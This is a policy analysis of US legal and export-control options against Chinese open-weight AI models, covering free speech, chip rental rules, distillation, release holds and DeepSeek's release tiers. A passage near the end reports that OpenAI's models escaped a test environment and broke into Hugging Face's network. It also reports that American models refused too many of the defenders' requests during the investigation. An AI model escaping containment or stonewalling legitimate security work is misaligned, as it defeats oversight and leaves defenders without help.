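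Other courts have given a program's effects a lot of weight. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech. But it upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting the program or linking to it, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, which programmers write and can read. A training process sets the weights, and a person who looks through billions of them learns almost nothing about what the developer thinks. The *Bernstein* panel did not decide whether its reasoning covered object code, and weights are even less readable.

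On the other hand, researchers publish weights so that others can examine them, test the researchers' claims and build on their work. Developers also choose training data and instructions that shape what a model tells people, which is a little like editing. The Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and disseminating information is speech, and it applied this even to data about doctors' prescriptions.

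A court would probably find that publishing weights has some First Amendment protection, though less than publishing a book. It would then ask what the government was trying to prevent. A rule limited to models that can carry out serious cyberattacks would have a fair chance of being upheld, at least if it worked. Officials would have trouble showing that it worked if people could easily download the same files from a Chinese site.

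### The right to receive foreign material

Z.ai could not easily make these arguments itself, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Z.ai's American users do have those rights, including the right to receive publications from abroad.

A 1962 law told the Post Office to hold certain foreign mail that officials considered communist political propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, a publisher and writer, sued after the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the law without dissent. It reasoned that many people would be afraid to ask for material that the government had labelled propaganda.

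*Lamont* matters because some objections to Chinese models concern their political content. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* objects that a Chinese model still repeats Communist Party positions when it runs on an American server, for example by denying the Tiananmen Square massacre. Customers may reasonably worry about this, but a ban on that ground would look much like the law in *Lamont*. Officials would do better to base a ban on the models' insecure code and hacking ability. They could not simply reuse the argument that won *TikTok v. Garland*, because a downloaded model running on an American server need not send any data to China.

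### The options the administration has considered

Officials discussed most of these powers in 2025 but used none of them against Chinese open-weight models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), they considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List and publishing a security warning. They also considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department circulated draft rules based on its supply-chain powers. Officials who feared regulation would hold back innovation stopped all these efforts.

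Americans may still download the models of a company on the Entity List, such as Zhipu. A source told Axios that adding the laboratories to the list would effectively cut off US access without a licence, which exaggerates what a listing does.

Interest in restrictions revived after Kimi K3 came out. But the White House left open models out of its voluntary testing framework. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that restricting the use of Chinese models was a separate fight over access and procurement.

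By November, the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed a milder measure that would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage companies from relying on the models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

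Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service, would be one of the companies affected. It replied that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models", and that it runs a limited number of open-source Chinese models only through approved US-based providers, which it said keeps its data and operations separate. That is a good answer to the fear that customers' messages will end up in China, but it does not address the possibility that the model itself behaves badly. That possibility is why Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, told Reuters that risks remain even on American infrastructure.

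A disclosure rule would also face a free-speech challenge, because it would force companies to say something. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld mandatory country-of-origin labels on meat. The next year it struck down part of a rule that made companies state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a reference to minerals that finance war in Central Africa. A plain statement that a chatbot uses Alibaba's Qwen resembles the meat label. If the government also required wording that implied the chatbot was unsafe, the rule would be easier to challenge.

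*Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that labels would be meaningless unless the government also published thorough tests of the models. That seems too strong, since a label could prompt a business customer to ask its supplier about the model. Still, most people who saw "Qwen" at the bottom of a web page would not know what to do with that information.

The House committees had been investigating the same companies since April, starting with Airbnb and Anysphere. They added DoorDash in July, when the House Homeland Security Committee said it wanted tailored safeguards for sensitive and high-risk uses. The committees acknowledged that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. Bot Mutiny found no allegation of lawbreaking in the part of the November report that it read.

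The report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists among them an "AI bill of materials", which would record the models inside a product, and a ban on using Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions. A bill of materials would give customers and officials more information than a notice on a website, because each supplier would have to pass it on to the next company.

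### Five cases

**A company runs GLM on its own servers.** A furniture maker in Ohio downloads GLM-5.2 and uses it to answer customers' emails. No federal rule forbids this. Commerce could ban GLM under its supply-chain powers, but the company would argue that Z.ai has no interest in its copy and that the Berman Amendment protects the download. Officials would also have trouble detecting the use, since the company pays Z.ai nothing and sends no data to China. They would depend on whistleblowers, demands for records and perhaps a disclosure rule. Many companies would obey anyway, because a willful violation of IEEPA can bring up to 20 years in prison.

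**An American cloud company offers GLM to its customers.** The supply-chain powers work much better here because the service is advertised publicly, a few companies dominate the market, and all of them have large government contracts to protect. Commerce could order them to remove GLM from their catalogues and check online that they had complied. A liability rule like the one officials considered in 2025 might have a similar effect, since few providers have tested the models they host. Microsoft states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. But a customer could still rent an ordinary server from the same company and install GLM on it. To stop that, Commerce would have to make cloud companies monitor what their customers run.

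**An American company retrains GLM and gives it a new name.** Perplexity, an American search company, did something similar in 2025 when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove Chinese censorship and published the result as R1 1776. A supply-chain rule could cover such models if Commerce wrote it to include derivatives. The company would have a stronger free-speech argument than Z.ai, especially if it had retrained the model to change its answers about politics. Enforcement would depend on tracing the model's origin. Experts can sometimes do this by comparing two models' weights or how they break up text. An independent developer first identified the model behind Composer 2, according to Bot Mutiny. If the company keeps its new weights private, BIS could also restrict their export as unpublished American technology.

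**A federal contractor uses GLM.** A contractor that writes software for the Pentagon would probably break the section 1532 ban if it used GLM for that work. The law firm Freshfields says the ban applies to work under contracts with defence and intelligence agencies, and that contractors must check where the AI they use comes from and who owns it. A programmer could therefore cause a violation by using a coding assistant without knowing it contains a Chinese model. The Pentagon can ask for certifications, inspect records and cancel the contract, and a contractor that knowingly lies to get paid risks a lawsuit for three times the government's losses. On a civilian contract, GLM may be allowed unless the contract bans it.

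**A public site offers GLM for download.** Commerce could try to use its supply-chain powers to order Hugging Face to remove the files, or BIS could first amend the exclusion for published software and then require a licence to send the weights abroad. Either would face the strongest legal objections of the five cases, because the site is distributing published material to the public for free. *Corley* would help the government if it could show that the weights were as directly harmful as a program for breaking copy protection. Hugging Face would be easy to find and would probably obey a court order. But Americans could still download GLM from ModelScope, because it is in China, outside the reach of that order, and the United States has no general system for blocking foreign websites.

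## Chips, rented computing and distillation

US officials can make GLM-5.2's successor slower and more expensive to train, though they cannot remove GLM-5.2 itself from a Chinese website. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips running for weeks or months. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, which remain subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) wherever they are. Anyone with enough storage can copy a model, but a developer that needs more chips needs someone to supply them. Many Chinese developers also appear to distil American models by training their own models on the answers. The companies that run the American models can close those developers' accounts.

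Cutting off chips or answers does nothing about models that already exist, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, which requires many linked chips. In post-training, the developer trains it on a much smaller set of worked examples and practice tasks so that it follows instructions, writes code and reasons through problems. Another model's answers help most in post-training, because they can serve as worked examples.

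Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told VOA (2026) that defences against distillation would have an effect sooner, because they hamper post-training for intermediate releases. He expected limits on remote computing to have a major impact on the pretraining of flagship models. Z.ai's releases in November fit this pattern. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report. Its next flagship, GLM-5.5, designed with roughly 3 trillion parameters, was late.

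The two stages are partly linked. A developer that can't get another model's answers can have its own model attempt each problem many times and keep the correct solutions, but that takes computing power too. So a developer short of chips has more reason to use distillation, and would be even shorter of computing power if it lost access to it.

### Renting chips that a company may not buy

Since 2022, the United States has required a licence to ship Nvidia's widely used H100 chip to China. In October 2023 BIS tried to stop Chinese companies from ordering through affiliates abroad. It required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. But BIS did not say whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it.

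Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

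BIS warned about this business in May 2025 but did not ban it. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), it told suppliers to treat training models for Chinese companies in rented data centres as a red flag for military-intelligence or weapons uses. A supplier that saw no sign of such a use could reasonably continue. Moonshot seems to have benefited from this business. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

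### The rule of November 19

The rule on overseas computing added section 744.24 to the EAR. Under that section, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

The data centre can be in any foreign country. A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is covered. The rule also applies to customers from Macau and 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. Data centres in the United States fall outside the rule, as National Law Review points out, because their chips have not been exported.

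BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of roughly 15,800. It takes 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, to exceed the threshold.

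That is very little computing power for a leading developer. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 in 2024, on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. The same work would take 758 chips about five months. GLM-5 needed roughly twice as many operations as V3, so training it on those chips would take about ten months at the same efficiency, and a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take more than twelve years. A Chinese company can rent enough computing power without a licence to run experiments and do some post-training, but not to pretrain a competitive flagship model in a reasonable time.

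A developer might try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of several sites, but BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are linked physically or digitally. Sites that do not share work each have their own threshold. Using separate sites would help with jobs a developer can divide up, such as generating practice problems, but not with pretraining, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

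The rule also covers chips already in place. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia bought 2,000 B200s in 2025 for European customers and now wants to rent 400 of them to Moonshot. Those 400 have a total TPP of 14.4 million, so the operator needs a licence. This applies even though the chips will not move, because BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. If Moonshot rented only 300, the total would be 10.8 million and this section would not require a licence. But if another Chinese company then rented 100 more, the operator would need one, because the threshold applies to all such customers together.

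Under the rule, the chip seller must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether Chinese persons own or control any of them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that is training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one.

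The one exclusion is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those online shops use. BIS decides licence applications case by case, without the presumption of refusal that Anthropic faced in June. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. VOA reports that BIS gave the deadline as February 17, 2027, in its December 1 guidance.

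Another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS thinks smugglers are likely to divert chips to China through those countries. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, so an American cloud company can expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can.

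### Who has to obey, and whether BIS has the power

The rule places its duties on chip sellers and data centres, not on Moonshot or Z.ai. A data centre operator in Malaysia has a stronger reason to comply than a developer in Beijing would, because the operator will want more chips, spare parts and technical support from American companies, and BIS can put it on the Entity List if it ignores the rule.

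It is less clear that Congress gave BIS this power. The rule departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud services. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority, and Congress has not passed the Act. Lawyers made some of the same objections to the June order against Anthropic, but BIS can answer them better here because a chip is a physical item on its control list, and it has long regulated how people use such items.

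BIS also claims that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals. By its reading, a chip is "for" a Chinese company if that company is the data centre's main remote user, with more than half of its computing power. BIS recommended that violators report themselves. National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban had been in force for three years without the industry noticing. A data centre punished for a 2024 rental could cite BIS's own advice in its defence, but one that started a similar rental now could not.

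BIS can also use the new section to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for specified shipments. It could therefore restrict one supplier before its competitors, as it did with Anthropic in June, even though the threshold applies to everyone.

### Evidence of delays

The main evidence that the restrictions are slowing Chinese developers is the Reuters report of November 26, which relies on anonymous sources. It describes one delay that had already happened and several that people expected.

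| Claim | Who says so | Observed or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and had not done so | Two unnamed people | Observed by November 26 |
| Better defences against distillation were part of the reason | One of those people | An explanation for the observed delay |
| The computing rule could push the release to early 2027 or later | The same person | Expected |
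| Moonshot's flagship releases could come 12 months apart or more, instead of six | One unnamed person who knows its operations | Expected, if it loses all overseas computing |
| Limits on remote computing will have a major effect on pretraining | Kyle Chan | Expected |

The November rule probably did not cause Z.ai to miss its November date, because the rule had been in force for only a week and existing services had until February to get a licence. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes the delay to reduced access to chips, but the person who spoke to Reuters partly blamed distillation defences and mentioned the rule only as a threat to the new date. AI developers are often late for ordinary reasons, and Z.ai might have been too. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

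Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it trains on rented computing power and prefers overseas providers. The person familiar with its operations said capacity in China could not replace them, and estimated that Kimi K4 might not arrive until about mid-2027. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so its "usual" six months between releases is based on only two intervals. The estimate also assumes a complete loss of access, but smaller rentals are still allowed under the rule and larger ones may get a licence.

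Moonshot has reportedly been looking for computing power in Europe. The rule would still apply there, as it does in every foreign country, but Moonshot would avoid the separate licence requirement for new chips in Southeast Asia.

Suppliers reacted faster than developers. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. The Information reported that Moonshot had given up a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in an Indonesian data centre. Tom's Hardware reported that Bloomberg had found spare computing capacity in the region. If these reports are right, the rule was already changing who could get chips, though it was too early for the change to show up in finished models.

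In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP report, the Shanghai venture capitalist Bob Chen described the mood in the Chinese industry as worried but "not yet depressed". Zhang Yi, who founded the research firm iiMedia, expected acute short-term pressure on training. Jia Zijian, the founder of an education company, said firms that build products on existing models had hardly noticed the restrictions, because few of them train their own. This is to be expected from a restriction on inputs, since those firms can keep using models that are already public.

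### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about distillation

Answers are most valuable for distillation when they include the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem. American developers usually hide most of this text or show customers only a summary.

Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, The Business Times reports. In February it had reported about 16 million exchanges from some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and named three Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Better detection may explain part of the increase. OpenAI has said it disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning from its models, and linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

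These accusations are hard to check because Anthropic and OpenAI have the account records, and both compete with the companies they accuse. Moonshot told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily in July that K3's improvements came from original changes to the model's architecture. That could be true even if Moonshot also trained K3 on some of Claude's answers.

One unnamed person told Reuters that Anthropic's defences were working well enough to slow Moonshot down, and that Moonshot had started distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters. If the source is right, the defences protect Claude but only partly limit what Moonshot can learn from American models. The June order had a similar weakness.

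### How much distillation contributes

Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation, and the number of exchanges does not measure it. If the 200 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would contain about 400 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the text Zhipu used to train GLM-5. That total, shared among several companies, is small for pretraining but very large for post-training, where a few thousand excellent examples can change how a model behaves. Some of the exchanges may have been ordinary use or testing.

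Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models are trained on the answers of ChatGPT and other American models, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). This is good evidence that the practice is common. But measuring its effect would require training the same model with and without the American answers, and no developer accused of distillation has published such a test.

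### What US law offers against distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI's contracts forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. If a customer does so, the developer can close the account and sue for damages. Closing an account is quick, but the customer can open another under a false name or buy access through a reseller. A lawsuit would be slow, and the damages would be hard to collect in China.

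Trade-secret law offers larger penalties, and it can apply to conduct abroad if someone committed an act in the United States that furthered the theft. But the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects only information that its owner keeps secret, and it expressly allows reverse engineering. A developer can hardly call a model's answer secret after selling it to a customer. The developer has a stronger claim over reasoning that the model hides from users, especially if someone used false identities to extract it, because the act counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret.

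*Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) might also help an AI developer. Compulife had a secret database of life insurance prices and let the public look up individual quotes online. A competitor used a program to collect millions of them. The Eleventh Circuit held that the competitor could be liable for taking the database, even though anyone could see any single quote. An AI developer could argue that collecting millions of answers similarly takes the model's abilities. The comparison is imperfect because Compulife's quotes came directly from the database, while a model's answers are not copies of its weights.

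The Treasury could use the 2023 law on stolen trade secrets to sanction a company that distils American models, but officials would first have to decide that what it took was a trade secret. Putting the company on the Entity List would be easier but would probably do less, since Z.ai is already on the list and Anthropic still accuses it of distilling Claude. Congress could reduce the doubt by defining unauthorised distillation in a statute and making it a separate ground for sanctions. Until then, the American developers' own defences will probably matter more than the courts.

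### Why the restrictions may not hold

Chinese developers could turn to Chinese chips. AFP reported that DeepSeek was training its next flagship models on Huawei hardware. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said his company is training the next generation of Qwen on its own chips. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Zhipu and DeepSeek had been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. He thought Moonshot and Alibaba relied more heavily on Nvidia chips overseas.

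Huawei's chips are still much weaker than Nvidia's. Its upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware, about half as many as Nvidia's 2022 H100. On 4-bit numbers it performs 2,000 trillion, compared with up to 50,000 trillion for Nvidia's new Rubin R200. By BIS's measure, a developer would need about 1,500 of these Huawei chips to match the computing power it can rent abroad without a licence. Huawei can compensate by connecting more chips, but a larger system uses more electricity and has more parts that can fail during a long training run.

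Huawei would also have to make enough chips. Triolo said China's chip industry still struggled to supply enough computing power for training. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made in foreign factories.

Smugglers are another source of American chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department said one network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At around $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, or about seven times the rental threshold. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. That range is too wide to determine how much smuggling offsets the official controls.

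Developers can also get more out of the chips they have. Z.ai says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If outside tests confirm this, the company may need its delayed flagship less than it originally planned. But American developers can adopt similar methods and have more chips to use them on, so greater efficiency helps Z.ai make better models but may not help it catch up.

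Some analysts think the controls will eventually strengthen China's chip industry by giving it customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. Zhang called the controls a possible "accelerator" and predicted that the move to Chinese hardware would become irreversible once the chips and software worked well together. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors they expected Chinese developers to depend increasingly on domestic chips. Chan expects the performance gap with American models to widen in the near term while the Chinese industry becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

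This argument is plausible but easy to overstate. Beijing was supporting domestic chips long before the November rule and would probably have continued even if Washington had allowed unlimited rentals. The controls may speed up the shift to domestic chips by a few years. Whether they are worth it for Washington depends partly on how much those years matter and on whether Huawei can make good chips in large numbers.

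### What 2027 could show

BIS's licensing decisions will come first. If BIS licenses most of the existing data centres, Moonshot will keep some of its overseas computing, and the estimate of a year between flagships will no longer apply. If BIS refuses most of them and Kimi K4 still arrives early in 2027, chips abroad were less important to Moonshot than its insiders claimed. A release in mid-2027 after many refusals would support the insiders' account, particularly if developers that train in China kept to their schedules.

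Chan judges Chinese chips by how well a model performs when its developer trained it entirely on domestic hardware. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. One strong model trained only on Chinese chips would show that such training is possible. Several developers would have to do it more than once, at a reasonable cost, before Washington could be said to have lost most of its influence over training in China.

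The effect of distillation may be easier to see in the Chinese developers' intermediate releases, which depend more on post-training. If those releases improve more slowly after Google and Meta also tighten their defences, answers from American models were probably contributing a lot. If they keep improving at the same rate, the Chinese developers either did not need those answers or found another way to get them.

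If DeepSeek doesn't release the weights of an expected flagship model, it will be harder to tell why, because under its December policy the company may finish a model and withhold the weights. People looking for evidence of a chip shortage will also have to check whether DeepSeek has started offering the model through its own API.

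## What a hold achieves when other developers are free to release

The officials and companies that held models back in 2026 wanted to give defenders more time. While a model with strong hacking skills is unavailable to the public, software makers can fix the flaws it would help attackers find, and hospitals and banks can install the fixes. The hold does less good if attackers can get the same help from another developer's model.

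A hold of two or three weeks probably covers only the beginning of the work of repairing software flaws, although AI may speed that work up. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Customers then have to install the fix. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of a set of critical flaws after a fix became available.

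### How much time a hold gains

No agency has published a way to estimate the benefit of a hold. The formula here is a simple illustration devised for this comparison. H is the length of the hold, and T is the time until a developer outside the hold releases an equally capable model, both measured from the day the held model would otherwise have come out. The time gained is min(H, T), the shorter of the two.

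If a hold lasts 30 days and a rival releases an equally capable model after 10, defenders gain 10 days, because attackers can use the rival's model for the other 20.

The table applies this to three holds: the 18 days of the June order against Anthropic, the 30-day maximum for government review in the June executive order, and the 90 days in an earlier draft of that order.

| Length of hold | A rival already has the capability | An American rival is 7 weeks behind | An open-weight developer is 4 months behind |
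|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 0 days gained | 18 days gained | 18 days gained |
| 30 days | 0 days gained | 30 days gained | 30 days gained |
| 90 days | 0 days gained | 49 days gained | 90 days gained |

If nobody else has the capability when the hold begins, a hold of 18 or 30 days ends before either competitor catches up, so binding the American rival too would add nothing. With a 90-day hold, binding the rival would add 41 days of delay, because the open-weight developer would then be the first to catch up. The case for rules that cover every American developer is therefore much stronger for long holds than for short ones.

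If a rival already has the capability, even a long hold gains nothing. That would be true of the June order if GPT-5.5 could already do what worried officials about Fable 5, as Anthropic claimed. If the administration was right that Fable 5 could do much more than GPT-5.5, the order may have gained the full 18 days.

The seven-week figure is Epoch AI's estimate of the median time a leading model has stayed at the top. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The figure is an imperfect proxy for how far behind a rival is. A model can take the overall lead because it is better at mathematics, without being better at hacking. A rival can also match the leader's hacking skills before overtaking it overall.

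The model leaves out how easily people can misuse the rival's product. An American rival that keeps its weights private can filter requests and close suspicious accounts, so its release might leave defenders with part of their advantage. An open-weight release would end that advantage permanently.

The model also assumes that defenders can use the time well. But in June they lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 along with everyone else, and the organisations on Lutnick's list got Mythos 5 back only five days before Fable 5 began returning to the public. Anthropic's own decision in April helped defenders more, because selected partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the company released Fable 5, which Huang and Li of the Wall Street Journal call a public version of Mythos.

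A hold may also slow competitors that train on American models' answers, because they can't collect answers from a model that only a few approved organisations may use.

### How far behind open-weight developers are

In May 2026 Epoch estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. This lag is the time it takes an open model to match a closed model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the lag on cyber tasks was four to seven months. Later estimates have been as high as nine months.

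The British figure is closest to the officials' concern because it covers computer security. A general index covers much more, and developers can train models to do well on well-known benchmarks, which makes the gap look smaller than it is in practical work. The gap can also disappear on a single task, as it did for Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 when Anthropic repeated the June demonstration.

The holds in the table last at most 90 days, so they would gain the same amount of time whether the lag is four months or nine. A six-month hold on all American developers would gain only four months if the lag is four months, as Epoch estimates, but the full six if it is nine.

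The restrictions on computing power and distillation work in a similar way. If they delay a Chinese flagship model by half a year, a 30-day hold achieves no more than before, but a much longer hold could become worthwhile.

The gap can also narrow when American developers slow down. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The delay may make that model safer, but it gives other developers two more months to catch up.

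### Whether the holds sent users to Chinese models

Five Democratic senators argued in an August letter that the holds were helping Chinese developers (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers, but objected that customers could not predict when the government would restrict an American model and would therefore adopt Chinese ones to avoid that risk.

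Americans were using more Chinese models. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of usage on OpenRouter fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, Dawn reported. On the platform of Vercel, an American software company, DeepSeek's share of AI usage rose from 1% in April to 23% in June, according to Huang and Li.

Most of this shift cannot have been a response to the holds. The order to Anthropic came on June 12, when the period covered by the OpenRouter figures was nearly over. According to a Yicai headline of November 30, which appears alongside the article by 刘, Chinese models had led weekly usage for 31 weeks in a row, a run that began in late April, about six weeks before the order.

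Price is a better explanation. DeepSeek's share of usage on Vercel reached 23% while its share of spending stayed in the low single digits. If that share was 3%, its customers paid about a tenth as much for the same usage as customers of other models. Dawn also reported that open models were already gaining users because closed ones kept getting more expensive.

Many businesses use both US models and cheaper Chinese ones. DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang wrote on X that his company sent its most complex tasks to Fable and simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, divides its work similarly. A company that needed Fable for difficult tasks in June would have found a cheaper Chinese model a poor replacement. It might have turned to GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model first, so the holds probably shifted less work to Chinese models in the short term than the senators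 feared.

The holds could still change how companies plan. Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, told Dawn that depending on one frontier model makes a product much less reliable if the model can suddenly disappear. He said companies no longer buy from only one AI developer. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music start-up, said that losing Fable had made him see open models as an alternative. These are the views of only two founders, but their reasoning makes sense, because a company that keeps a downloaded model on its own servers can go on using it during any hold.

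Weekly usage figures could help separate these effects. If the order drove customers away, Chinese models' share should have jumped after June 12, and some customers should have returned once Fable 5 was back in July. Chinese models still led in November, which fits either a lasting price advantage or lasting distrust of American suppliers.

The senators offered two other pieces of evidence, one of which was that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List roughly doubled after the order. That description fits Zhipu, which is listed in Hong Kong. But Zhipu published GLM-5.2 around the same time, so investors may have been reacting to a good model as well as to Anthropic's troubles.

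The other concerns the breach of Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the company's network. According to the senators, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate because the American ones refused too many of its requests. The American models were available, so a hold did not directly cause this, but the case shows that safeguards can drive away the defenders that officials want to help. The senators suspected that American developers were making their models too cautious in order to avoid trouble with the government.

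An order withdrawing a model people already use is likely to damage trust more than a delay before launch. OpenAI's customers had not yet built anything on GPT-5.6 when the government asked the company to limit it. If officials published a fixed review period, businesses could plan for it. The senators wanted Congress to pass a law creating a public process, and they asked the administration to explain within 30 days how it would treat developers with comparable capabilities consistently. They also asked whether the administration had assessed the risk of encouraging people to use Chinese models.

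### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

A hold lasting longer than four months would achieve more if Chinese developers also held back their releases. American officials have no good way to force them to, but some of these developers have begun to set limits of their own.

On December 3, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Zhidx, describes it in detail. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek assesses publishing a model's weights separately from offering the same model through its website or API.

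For each danger, DeepSeek first asks what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, it must also test the model in the form people will download, without the filters DeepSeek uses on its own service.

DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each danger by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading closed models (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, Beijing News). A model's overall ranking does not count, so it could be in the top tier for hacking and the bottom tier for biology.

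| Tier | Capability in one area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards, tests without filters, and approval by an internal ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
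| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, and an analysis showing a documented safety margin below the company's red lines |

The red lines mark risks that DeepSeek would not accept. The company based them on a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), lists five red lines across the four areas. The red lines take account of where people would use the model and who might misuse it, as well as what it can do. DeepSeek can therefore still publish a model in tier L3 if it decides that the remaining risk is low enough.

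Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on some test of hacking skill and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 would be in L2. If Moonshot then published a model that scored 75, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 and its release would no longer need the committee's approval, even though it would be just as dangerous as before. If several developers adopted this policy, the least cautious one could lower the requirements for all the others by publishing first.

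A second model with the same skills adds less danger than the first, but small additions by several developers can add up to a large risk. DeepSeek's policy requires the company to estimate both how much risk a release adds and how much it contributes to the total.

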